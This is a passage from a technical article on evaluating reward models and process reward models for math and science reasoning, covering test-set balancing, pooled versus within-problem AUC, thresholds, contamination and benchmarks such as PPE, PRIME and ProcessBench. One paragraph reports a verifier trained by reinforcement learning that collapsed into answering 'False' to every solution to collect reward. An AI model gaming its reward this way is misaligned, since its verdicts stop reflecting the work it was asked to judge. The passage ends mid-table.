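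The teams that built the sets did all these checks themselves. An independent audit could start by having new experts label a few hundred randomly chosen cases without seeing the original labels. If they overturned 15 of 300 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 3% to 8%. The auditors should draw separate samples of positive and negative labels, since the formula uses both a and b. They should include cases where strong evaluators unanimously reject the label only as an additional sample, because checking those cases alone would find many errors but greatly overstate how common they are.

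## Test sets with final-answer labels

Step labels take experts hours of reading, while a program can check thousands of final answers in minutes. A tester can therefore sample as many solutions per problem as balancing requires. The procedure is:

1. Sample many solutions to each problem, for example 32, from one or more generators.
2. Extract each final answer and compare it with a reference answer.
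3. Drop every problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong.
4. Draw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, preferably from each remaining problem and not just in total.

If a generator solves a problem with probability p, then k samples include at least one right and one wrong answer with probability 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 32 samples, this probability is 88% for the class problem, which the generator solved in 93.5% of attempts, but only 3% for the trigonometry problem, which it solved in 0.1%.

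Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) follow the first three steps in PPE, a test set described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Four language models each wrote 32 responses to problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. The team dropped problems whose responses were all right or all wrong. They also dropped most problems with under 10% or over 90% right responses, partly to exclude answers that a model had guessed. This left 2,555 sets of 32 responses. Nearly all have between 4 and 28 right responses, so a tester could draw four right and four wrong responses from each of those.

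### Errors in matching answers

A program that compares text will reject 7/4 if the reference answer is 1¾. Frick and colleagues therefore converted mathematical answers to symbolic form and used a solver to test whether they were equal. Rule-based checkers can still fail on unusual notation. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one that rejects "4pi" because it does not recognise the expression as 4π.

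Balancing makes such errors more harmful because it oversamples the rarer class. Suppose a matcher rejects 3% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, and 90 of 100 solutions to a problem are right. On average it marks 2.7 right solutions as wrong, along with the 10 that are wrong, so 21% of the negative labels are false. A perfect evaluator would then have a balanced accuracy of only 89% on that problem. If only 10 of the 100 solutions are right, 0.3% of the negative labels are false. Accepting wrong answers does the most damage on hard problems, where right solutions are the rarer class.

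Matching errors can also keep problems in the set that step 3 should remove. If all 32 solutions to a problem are correct and the matcher rejects each with a probability of 3%, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a negative label. The problem then stays in the set, even though all its negative labels are wrong. Requiring at least 10% of each class reduces that chance to 1.5% if the errors are independent, but they often aren't, because solutions to the same problem tend to use the same notation. Reading a sample of the negative cases from easy problems is therefore worthwhile.

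### The effect of dropping problems

Dropping single-class problems probably lowers the measured TPR and leaves the TNR about the same. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that 15 evaluators accepted right answers more reliably on easier problems, but their rejection of wrong answers had no consistent relation to difficulty. A problem with only right solutions tends to be easy, so removing it takes out cases that evaluators usually accept. Removing a problem with only wrong solutions doesn't affect the TPR.

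Balancing within each problem lowers the TPR further. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90% of solutions correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. An evaluator accepts 95% of correct solutions to easy problems and 75% of those to hard ones. In the full set, 90% of correct solutions come from easy problems, so the TPR is 93%. Sampling the same number of correct solutions from every problem lowers the same evaluator's TPR to 85%.

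The choice of generator also affects the test set, because a stronger generator leaves harder problems. All 14 reward models that Frick and colleagues tested had a lower average AUC on solutions by GPT-4o-mini than on solutions by Gemma-2-9B. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes, but the comparison does not separate this effect from the difference in problems.

### Pooled and within-problem AUC

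The earlier example of an evaluator that only recognises easy problems used the same mix. Its AUC was 0.90 with all the problems pooled and 0.50 within any one problem. The pooled figure comes from these pairs of a random right and a random wrong solution:

| Right solution from | Wrong solution from | Share of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| an easy problem | a hard problem | 81% | 1 |
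| an easy problem | an easy problem | 9% | ½ |
| a hard problem | a hard problem | 9% | ½ |
| a hard problem | an easy problem | 1% | 0 |

The credits, weighted by their shares, add up to 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same pooled and within-problem figures for two questions with ten responses each.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

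pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem, and the within-problem AUC is computed over all such pairs together. In the example, λ is 18% with one easy and one hard problem but only 0.36% with 50 of each. A pooled AUC over 100 problems therefore almost entirely reflects comparisons between solutions to different problems. With one solution per problem, λ is zero.

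Pooling solutions across problems can change the interpretation of a result. Bulut reconstructed a method that uses a model's internal signals over the first four tokens to predict whether a solution will succeed. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, but its AUC within problems was 0.496, which is indistinguishable from chance. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the solutions had a pooled AUC of 0.873. Neither predictor is a reward model, but AUC is calculated the same way for any score.

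A pooled AUC can also rank two evaluators in the wrong order, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns for data of mixed difficulty. Suppose a second evaluator has no information about difficulty but scores the right solution higher in 80% of right-wrong pairs, so its AUC is 0.80 both pooled and within problems. The evaluator that only recognises easy problems has a higher pooled AUC (0.90) but a lower AUC within problems (0.50).

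Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem removes the advantage of recognising easy problems, but the pooled AUC can still differ from the within-problem AUC. For example, an evaluator might give right and wrong solutions scores of 0.95 and 0.85 on easy problems, and 0.30 and 0.10 on hard ones. Its within-problem AUC is 1. If the set has about as many easy problems as hard ones, the evaluator's pooled AUC is about 0.75, because wrong solutions to easy problems outrank right solutions to hard ones.

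The direct remedy is to compute an AUC for each problem and average them, as Zhou and colleagues do. These averages are noisy when there are only a few samples per problem. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead compares attempts at different questions with the same difficulty score. Holding difficulty constant reduced its method's AUC lead over a model's stated confidence from 0.08 to 0.05, so some of the original lead came from recognising difficulty.

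### Selecting an answer and filtering a collection

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning with relative rewards need a high within-problem AUC because both compare solutions to the same problem. A filter that keeps the most reliable solutions from a large collection needs a high pooled AUC, measured on the mix of problems it will handle. Knowing which problems are easy helps with filtering, but a test set balanced within each problem would not measure that knowledge.

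The two evaluators with pooled AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 illustrate this. Given one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, the first picks the right one half the time and the second 80% of the time. If each keeps the half of the whole collection that it scores highest, the first keeps all the solutions to easy problems, and 90% of those are right. About 72% of the solutions the second keeps are right, assuming its scores for right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width. However, the first evaluator's set contains no solutions to hard problems, which would be a serious drawback in training data.

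Weighted voting can choose a wrong answer even when the reward model ranks every right solution above every wrong one. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, four solutions share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only right solution scores 2. The within-problem AUC is 1, but the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2.

Zhou and colleagues also measured five language models' certainty, meaning how strongly each model favoured particular next tokens. For every model and all four ways of calculating certainty, it predicted which questions a model tends to solve better than it predicted which responses to a single question were right. The researchers then used certainty early in a response to decide how many responses to sample, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. This method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a plain majority vote over 256 responses, and generated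 17.6% as many tokens.

### Normalised scores and sampled pairs in PPE

Frick and colleagues used two measures that limit the effect of difficulty. The first is a ROC curve drawn after rescaling the scores of each prompt's 32 responses:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The paper does not explicitly state that the curve pools the prompts, but pooling seems likely because rescaling the scores within each prompt would not change a separate curve for each prompt. The rescaling removes differences between prompts in the level and range of the scores, so an evaluator that recognises easy problems but otherwise scores at random would have an AUC of about 0.50.

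Rescaling stretches tiny differences between scores to the full range from 0 to 1, and a single extreme score squeezes all the others together. It also gives the best response to every prompt a score of 1, however low its original score was.

A larger distortion occurs when the share of right solutions varies between problems. Suppose an evaluator ranks solutions perfectly within each problem, with scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1. On an easy problem, where 90% of solutions are right, the right ones fill the range from 0.1 to 1. On a hard problem, where 10% are right, the wrong ones fill the range from 0 to 0.9. Many right solutions to easy problems therefore score below wrong solutions to hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the pooled AUC is about 0.68, even though the within-problem AUC is 1. Balancing each problem before rescaling would prevent this, because the right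 solutions would always fill the upper half of the range.

For the other measure, which needs no rescaling, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs of one right and one wrong response from each prompt and measured how often the evaluator preferred the right one. This rate is a direct estimate of the average within-problem AUC. They used only five pairs because language-model judges cannot easily compare 32 responses at once. A reward model scores each response separately, so a tester could use every pair, which would be 256 pairs for a prompt with 16 right and 16 wrong responses.

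The scores are for 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the choice of measure matters. On MATH, eight of the ten reward models with both results had a lower AUC than pair accuracy, which is consistent with the distortion from unequal shares. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B beat Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on pair accuracy, 0.68 to 0.65, but lost on AUC, 0.62 to 0.66. Pair accuracy is more relevant for choosing among answers to one problem.

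### SCI-VerifyBench and judging with a reference answer

A reward model given only the problem and the solution has to estimate whether the answer is right, while an evaluator that also receives the reference answer can check whether the two answers are equivalent. Testing with the reference is realistic for reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, but not for best-of-n on a new problem, which has no reference. Outcome accuracy with a reference is therefore not comparable with outcome accuracy without one, such as the results on Sun and colleagues' MATH500 set.

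In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built SCI-VerifyBench to test how well models judge answers against a reference. It has 500 cases in each of five areas: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions. In each area, 350 cases are language model responses and 150 are synthetic answers that express the reference in another form, for instance by factoring a formula. The team favoured cases on which five language models disagreed with each other or with the human experts, which makes the set much harder than a random sample of answers. They kept only cases on which the experts agreed.

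Zheng, Huang and colleagues describe the set as balanced by construction and report only accuracy. Their balancing method may let an evaluator use whether a response is synthetic or real as a cue to its correctness. If all 150 synthetic responses in an area are correct, as intended, then a balanced set of 500 must also include 100 correct and 250 incorrect real responses. A rule that accepted every synthetic response and rejected every real one would have an accuracy of 80%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 82.2%. Separate results for synthetic and real responses would show whether an evaluator relied on this cue.

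GPT-5's results suggest that it did not. Its accuracy was 84.9% overall and 82.6% in mathematics, but below 50% on the equivalent answers in mathematics and physics. If the result below 50% covers the 150 synthetic mathematics cases, GPT-5 must have judged over 96% of the real mathematics cases correctly. In nearly all its mathematics mistakes, it would then have rejected a right answer written in an unfamiliar form.

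Accuracy also depended on the prompt. A different wording raised gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 70.3% to 78.1%, a change far larger than the standard error of about 0.9 points.

### PRIME

PRIME has about 2,530 cases from university-level mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, including engineering topics. Eighteen experts gave each solution two labels. The outcome label is positive if the final answer matches the reference, and the overall label is positive only if the reasoning is also sound. General language models receive the reference answer, judge the reasoning and the answer separately, and accept a solution overall only if they accept both.

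To find difficult cases for PRIME, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B judge each solution eight times and kept only the solutions on which its verdicts varied. Accuracy on PRIME therefore does not indicate accuracy on ordinary solutions, and the selection may disadvantage gpt-oss-120B and similar models.

The paper does not give the class balance, but its results allow an estimate. The rates at which evaluators detected faulty reasoning behind right answers are all consistent with a group of 429 such solutions, or 17% of the set. If the published F1 scores treat valid solutions as the positive class, between 40% and 47% of solutions are valid. Including the 17% with right answers but faulty reasoning, between 57% and 64% have right answers. The set is therefore fairly close to balanced on both labels.

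| Evaluator | Outcome accuracy | Overall accuracy | Gap in points | Faulty solutions with right answers that it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.7% | 65.9% | 1.8 | not reported |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 15.4 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 10.5 | 29.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 9.3 | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 88.6% | 3.0 | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 88.1% | 2.1 | not reported |

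An evaluator that compared answers perfectly and ignored the reasoning would have an outcome accuracy of 100% and an overall accuracy of 83%. CompassVerifier-32B, which specialises in comparing answers, has a gap of nearly 17 points between the two scores. Apart from Math-Verify, the evaluators in the table differ by up to four points in outcome accuracy but by up to 15 in overall accuracy. Outcome accuracy therefore gives little indication of how well they judge reasoning.

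However, a small gap does not prove careful reading. Math-Verify, a program that compares answers by rule and never reads the reasoning, has a gap of only 1.8 points. It wrongly rejects many right answers, but some of those come from faulty solutions, and rejecting a faulty solution counts as correct under the overall label. In one such case, the "4pi" example, the solution calculates a circle's area with the formula for its circumference and reaches the right number by coincidence.

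Neither benchmark reports ROC curves, and most of the evaluators return only a verdict. A tester could draw a rough curve by collecting several verdicts on each solution and using the share that accept it as the score. Eight verdicts, as in PRIME's selection step, would give nine possible scores.

### Testing reasoning among right answers

A high within-problem AUC on final-answer labels shows that an evaluator's scores depend on more than how easy the problem is, but not that the evaluator checks the reasoning. It might solve the problem itself and compare answers, or rely on a feature such as length that happens to differ between right and wrong solutions.

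Like outcome accuracy, an outcome ROC curve can penalise strict judgement. If a share f of the right answers come from faulty reasoning, a perfect judge of reasoning, which rejects them, has

AUC = 1 − f / 2

An evaluator that checks final answers perfectly but ignores the reasoning has an AUC of 1. On PRIME, f is about 27% to 30%, so one that evaluates reasoning perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.86.

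Testing only on solutions with right answers separates the ability to judge reasoning from the ability to recognize a right answer. For each problem, the tester collects sound and faulty solutions that reach the same right answer and computes the AUC among them. An evaluator that uses only the answer scores 0.50, and one that judges reasoning perfectly scores 1. Experts have to read the solutions, but only those with right answers.

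## Comparing evaluators that were trained on different data

Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024 and compared six PRMs on its 3,400 annotated solutions. Math-Shepherd's PRM, trained on rollout labels, had an average first-error F1 of 31.5 across the four problem collections. A PRM that the team trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5.

They took the gap as a warning about automatic labels. Rollout labels depend on the model that writes the endings, so they may not carry over to steps written by other models. Right answers reached by faulty reasoning also corrupt the labels, especially on hard problems. Both arguments are plausible, but the two PRMs differ in much more than the source of their labels:

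- **Base model.** Math-Shepherd's PRM is built on Mistral-7B, a general language model. The other is built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which specialises in mathematics.
- **Quantity.** The Math-Shepherd data contain 445,000 solutions and PRM800K about 75,000, so the smaller set won.
- **Problems and generators.** Math-Shepherd has GSM8K and MATH problems with solutions by small open models. PRM800K has only MATH problems, with solutions by GPT-4.
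- **Step format.** The PRM800K model learned to give its score at the blank line between steps, which is also how ProcessBench separates steps.

### Later results on one base model

In 2026, Jia and colleagues removed two of these differences by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the Math-Shepherd solutions and rollout labels, with a blank line after each step.

| Training data and base model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
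|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, Qwen | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| PRM800K, Qwen | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Changing the base model and format cut the gap from 20 points to 9 on GSM8K but widened it from 21 to 36 on Omni-MATH. The average gap is therefore not due to Qwen being the better base. An earlier PRM of the same kind in Jia and colleagues' comparison averaged 28.9, so the low score is not specific to their training run.

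A PRM trained on automatic labels can still score higher than one trained on human labels. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 17 points above the PRM trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on automatically labeled solutions where rollouts and a language-model judge agreed about the error. Its 72-billion-parameter version has the highest score in the comparison in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, April 2026).

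| Training labels | Base model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 |
| Final answers, same solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.2 |
| Human step labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 |
| Human step labels plus machine-made error types | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 |
| The same plus machine-labelled solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.5 |
| Rollouts and a language-model judge in agreement | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.5 |
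| Rollouts and a language-model judge in agreement | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 78.3 |

These PRMs all score below o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 87.9 when Zheng and colleagues (2024) prompted it to find the first error.

The first two rows of the table use the same solutions. Jia and colleagues' method of learning step scores from final answers scored 40.2, so final answers were more useful than rollout labels on these solutions, at least with the thresholds they used. In other rows, the labels and the amount of data often change together. Pala and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had about 1.5 million automatic annotations, compared with about 400,000 training samples for their best model.

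Pala and colleagues come closest to isolating the value of richer labels. Their model that scored 65.2 uses the same base model and human-labelled corpus as the one that scored 56.5. For each step that a person had marked as wrong, a language model recorded whether the error was mathematical or a conflict with earlier steps, and the team dropped cases where the language model found no error. The PRM first predicts the error types, then scores the step in a second pass. On PRMBench, it scored 65.0 with separate passes and 64.4 without them, while the ordinary PRM800K model scored 58.3. The two-pass design therefore explains little of the gain on PRMBench, and the extra labels, the filtering or other changes in training must explain the rest.

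Pala and colleagues report an average ProcessBench score of 58.5 for the older PRM800K model, but Zheng and colleagues report 56.5. The 58.5 is probably a misprint, because the gains Pala and colleagues list for the four collections average 8.7 points, which is the difference between 65.2 and 56.5.

Another experiment suggests that the solutions matter as much as the labels. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 PRM800K solutions, half of them flawed, and kept only one label per solution, which marked whether it contained an error. A PRM trained from Qwen3-4B on these labels averaged 64.3, close to one trained on the step labels of the same solutions. The same method averaged 40.2 with the Math-Shepherd solutions and the Qwen2.5-Math base. This 24-point gap has several possible causes, because the base models differ and the PRM800K labels still come from people who read the steps. Mislabelling flawed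 solutions as correct probably explains little of the gap. When the team replaced a fifth of the sound solutions with flawed ones and kept the label "correct", the average fell only to 62.0.

Nikulkov's comparison controls for more but measures a smaller effect. Three PRMs built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same outcome-labelled data had average F1 scores of 44.9, 43.2 and 42.8 on ProcessBench. The standard error of such an average is about 1.1 points, based on the published rates for the PRM800K model and assuming that solutions are independent. The top model's lead of 1.7 points is therefore only about one standard error of the difference, unless a paired test reduces that error. Nearly half of the variance comes from GSM8K, which has 400 solutions but counts for a quarter of the average.

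### Rollout labels and human labels ask different questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, define the target of rollout training as

qₜ = P(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

ProcessBench instead tests whether a PRM can tell if the steps contain an error. A PRM that predicted qₜ perfectly would give the correct first step of the trigonometry problem a score of about 0.001, which ProcessBench would count as a false alarm.

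If this mechanism were the main problem, PRMs trained on rollouts should reject more sound solutions as problems get harder. The table shows the share of sound solutions for which each PRM reported no error.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, rollouts | 99.0% | 72.2% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| Math-Shepherd on Mistral, rollouts | 91.7% | 82.0% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
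| Math-Shepherd on Qwen, rollouts | 97.4% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| PRM800K on Qwen, human labels | 95.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% | 86.3% |

The first two rows fit the prediction, but the third does not. The Qwen-based PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels accepts over 90% of sound solutions in every dataset. It has the opposite weakness, locating only 4.2% of the errors in Omni-MATH.

Hard rollout labels can also cause this leniency. If each ending succeeds with probability qₜ, and a step counts as correct when any of k endings succeeds, the label is positive with probability 1 − (1 − qₜ)ᵏ. With eight endings, that probability passes one half when qₜ reaches 8.3%. A PRM that predicted its labels perfectly would therefore accept a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten. But repairs should be rare on olympiad problems, so the PRM probably also misses errors harder than those in its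 training data.

A tester can separate these explanations by giving the same steps both fresh rollout labels and human labels. If a PRM trained on rollout labels has a high AUC on the rollout labels and a low one on the human labels, it has learned to predict rollout labels but not human ones. If both AUCs are low, it has not learned to predict even the kind of label it was trained on.

Human labels can also differ in meaning. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they trained on PRM800K. Pala and colleagues marked neutral steps as free of errors but gave them a negative label for overall correctness, because such steps do not advance the solution. An evaluator that follows the overall-correctness label will give low scores to some steps that ProcessBench counts as correct. In a test on problems with images, Li and colleagues left out neutral steps.

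### A correction for class share

An evaluator trained mostly on correct cases learns to expect correct cases. Let s be its score, π the share of positives in training, and LR the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such a case is among correct cases than among incorrect ones. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the training cases scored 0.9 really are correct, Bayes' rule gives

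ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln LR + ln(π / (1 − π))

The last term depends only on the class share. With 90% positives it is ln 9, or about 2.2. On a balanced set it should be zero, so the tester subtracts it. For a test set with a share π′ of positives, the corrected odds are

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × (1 − π) / π × π′ / (1 − π′)

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. Dividing by 9 gives odds of 1, so s′ is 0.5. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.1, and 0.99 becomes 0.92.

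The correction can change a result considerably. Suppose ln LR is normally distributed with a mean of 2 for correct cases and −2 for incorrect ones, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. With the correction, the evaluator accepts 84% of correct cases and rejects 84% of incorrect ones. If the tester leaves the threshold at an uncorrected 0.5, the evaluator accepts 98% of correct cases but rejects only 46% of incorrect ones, and balanced accuracy falls from 84% to 72%. The AUC is 0.92 either way, because the correction doesn't change the order of the scores.

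If neutral steps count as positive, nearly 90% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are positive, so this example is realistic for PRMs trained on that dataset. If only steps labelled +1 count, the share is roughly 73% and the term to subtract falls from about 2.2 to 1.0. Two PRMs trained on the same annotations can therefore need different thresholds just because their developers treated neutral steps differently.

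The correction assumes that training and test data differ only in their proportions of correct and incorrect cases, not in what each kind of case looks like. This assumption holds under random subsampling but fails with a new generator or subtler errors. That is a serious limit here, since evaluators trained on different data usually face at least one unfamiliar generator. A single constant also cannot correct for a proportion of correct cases that varies between problems.

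The correction should also use the share of correct examples among the units being scored, whether those are steps or whole solutions. The MATH part of ProcessBench is fairly close to balanced by solution, since 406 solutions are error-free and 594 contain an error. But the error-free solutions average six steps, so if the first error falls on step 3 on average in the others, about 86% of the steps up to the first error are correct. A PRM trained on 90% positive labels therefore needs only a small correction when judging those steps.

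Reinforcement learning can harm an evaluator in ways that later correction can't fix. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write a critique of a solution and end with "True" or "False", and rewarded it when the verdict was right. About 75% of the solutions were incorrect, and the model soon tended to answer "False" to everything, which earned the reward about three-quarters of the time.

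Under that reward, "True" is the better answer only when the evidence favours correctness by more than three to one. A weak verifier rarely has such evidence, so always answering "False" is hard to beat. Yang and colleagues then sampled correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, and the problem went away. The formula above can correct a calibrated score that assumes the wrong class share, because the score still ranks solutions, but it can't correct a verifier that gives every solution the same verdict.

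### Choosing the threshold

Zheng and colleagues took yes-or-no predictions from four of the PRMs. The two PRMs from Skywork, a Chinese AI company, return scores, so the team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four collections. They then repeated the test with the best threshold for each collection.

| Skywork-PRM-7B | F1, GSM8K threshold | F1, own threshold |
|---|---|---|
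| GSM8K | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| MATH | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 21.0 | 23.1 |

On OlympiadBench, the new threshold raised the share of sound solutions passed from 31.9% to 48.1%, so it must have been more lenient. It also raised the share of errors located from 17.9% to 18.9%. A more lenient threshold can have this effect because an evaluator locates the first error only if it accepts every step before it, whereas in an ordinary yes-or-no test, accepting more cases never catches more errors. The old, stricter threshold flagged sound early steps in some flawed solutions, so the evaluator got no credit for the real error later on.

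Choosing the best threshold on each test collection raises Skywork's average only from 42.1 to 43.9. The PRM800K model scores 56.5, so the choice of threshold explains little of the gap between them.

Thresholds also complicate the comparison by Jia and colleagues. For each of three competing methods, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. On the Qwen base, these thresholds were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. For the Math-Shepherd baseline, they used the default yes-or-no verdicts. Since this baseline accepts more than 90% of sound solutions but misses most errors, a stricter threshold might have raised its score of 27.8 substantially.

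Their own method also kept the default verdicts, but they tried 20 values of its temperature, which controls how training spreads blame over the steps, and chose the one with the highest F1 on the same MATH part. They then included that part in the reported average. If the 20 settings were equally good and their errors independent, this selection would inflate the chosen setting's F1 by nearly 4 points on the MATH part and about 1 point in the average. The real effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring settings produce similar models.

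Leaving out the MATH part, which was used for tuning, cuts the method's lead over PQM, its closest competitor, from 2.1 points to 1.0 on the Qwen base. On a smaller Llama base, its lead over the runner-up falls only from 6.7 points to 6.2, so that result does not depend on the MATH part.

Li and colleagues chose one threshold per model by maximising the "validation F1". They do not state whether the validation cases are separate from those in the reported results. They compared two training objectives on four base models, and the differences in overall F1 ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points. With differences this small, the choice of cases used to set the threshold could affect which objective appears better.

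### Shared problems and generators

Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into PRM800K's training data. Later test sets that draw on the original test problems, including ProcessBench, can therefore overlap with the training data of PRMs trained on PRM800K. About nine in ten problems drawn at random from the original 5,000 would be in that training data.

An evaluator that has memorized the answer to a problem can judge a solution without checking its steps. If it memorized during training that the mean score in the class problem is 84, it can reject a solution ending in 83.33 without detecting the mistake in step 3. Memorization would raise outcome accuracy most, but it could also help the evaluator find the line where the numbers begin to diverge from the correct ones.

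Zheng and colleagues removed every PRM800K training sample whose problem also appears in ProcessBench. Jia and colleagues, who trained on the original PRM800K training split, do not describe doing this. If shared problems had inflated their score of 64.3, its lead over the PRM800K model of Zheng and colleagues should be largest on MATH. The lead is 6.6 points on MATH and between 6.5 and 9.9 on the other collections. Because the base models differ, this does not prove that the overlap had no effect, but there is no sign of a special advantage on problems that may have appeared in training.

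The base model's pretraining data may include web pages with the test problems and their answers, even if those problems have been removed from the PRM's training data. Evaluators built on the same base model at least have the same exposure from pretraining.

Generators can overlap as well. Qwen models wrote 69% of the solutions in ProcessBench, and a Qwen model inserted the step breaks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the base of most PRMs in the table above, wrote 397 of the 3,400 solutions. It is hard to predict which PRMs this favours. A PRM may detect errors more easily in a familiar style, but it may also share the weaknesses that caused its base model's errors. Reporting results separately for the 1,066 solutions by Llama models would show whether the ranking depends on the overlap.

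### Step breaks and scoring position

A PRM reads a solution from left to right and gives each score at a particular position. The PRM800K model of Zheng and colleagues scores each step at the second of the two line breaks after it. Li and colleagues insert a special marker after each step and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" there. If a tester leaves out the marker or reads the score one position too early, the result may mean very little.

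Nikulkov's results show how large this effect can be. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-8B, trained to compare whole responses by its score at the last position, preferred the better of two responses 90.3% of the time. Using its scores halfway through the responses, accuracy was 52.0%, close to chance. Some loss is inevitable because half of each response is missing. But adding a training term that teaches the model to predict the final score at every position raised halfway accuracy to 74.3%, with final accuracy at 90.4%, so the first halves contained information that the ordinary model had not learned to use in its halfway scores.

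An ORM trained only at the last position would look almost useless in a step test, regardless of what it had learned about errors. The ORM in Sun and colleagues' balanced tests avoided this problem because it was trained with a label on every token.

Some methods cannot use the same format as the others. ImplicitPRM, a competitor in the comparison by Jia and colleagues, calculates its scores from the probabilities that two language models assign to the text. Extra line breaks would change those probabilities, so the team added the breaks for every method except ImplicitPRM. This was reasonable, but it means the format is not quite constant across the comparison.

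Step size also affects how strict an evaluator looks, because splitting the same text into more steps gives the evaluator more chances to flag a correct one. A tester can measure this effect by splitting a sample of solutions into steps of two different sizes and comparing the verdicts.

### Equal F1 scores, opposite faults

Each of these mechanisms can make an evaluator more likely to accept solutions or more likely to reject them, and a single summary score doesn't show which. The table shows four evaluators on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, which has 207 flawed and 193 sound solutions. The first two are PRMs, and the others are general language models prompted to judge the solutions.

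| Evaluator | Errors located | Sound solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4% | 91.7% | 47.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 51.2% | 44.0% | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 7.7% | 100.0% | 14.3 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.5% | 7.8% | 13.1 |

Math-Shepherd's PRM fails to locate two-thirds of the errors but rarely rejects an error-free solution. EurusPRM-Stage2 locates half of the errors and rejects more than half of the error-free solutions. Their F1 scores differ by less than a point, both on this collection and on average over all four (31.5 and 31.3). The two language models are more extreme, as one accepts all 193 error-free solutions and the other accepts only 15.

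Given these rates, a stricter threshold might improve Math-Shepherd's PRM. But EurusPRM-Stage2 is weak on both classes, so moving its threshold would mostly replace one kind of mistake with the other.

F1 doesn't change when its two component accuracies are swapped, so it can hide that kind of clerical error. Jia and colleagues report that the SCAN method on the Qwen base locates 95.3% of GSM8K errors and passes 44.4% of sound solutions. On the other three collections, it locates at most 20.5% of errors and passes at least 90.0% of sound solutions, so the two GSM8K figures were probably swapped. The F1 is 60.6 in either order.

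### A protocol for comparing training data

To find out which training data produce the better evaluator, a tester should keep everything else the same and test every evaluator on every source:

1. Start all evaluators from one base model, with the same output layer, step format, scoring position and training settings. Repeat the comparison on a second base model.
2. Remove every problem in any of the test sets from all the training sets. Match the training sets by number of solutions, and also report the number of labels.
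3. Train one evaluator on each source and test each of them on held-out problems from all the sources.
4. Report the AUC, which needs no threshold. Then choose a threshold for each evaluator on separate problems, by the same rule for all, and report accuracy at that threshold.
5. Give the rates for correct and incorrect cases separately.
6. Resample whole problems to obtain confidence intervals for the differences, using the same resampled problems for all evaluators.

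The second base model is necessary because evaluator rankings can change with the base model. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, ImplicitPRM scored 0.7 points higher than PQM on Llama-3.2-3B but 5.6 points lower on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Step 3 produces a grid. Suppose that two sources, A and B, give these balanced accuracies:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 80% | 68% |
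| Trained on B | 66% | 72% |

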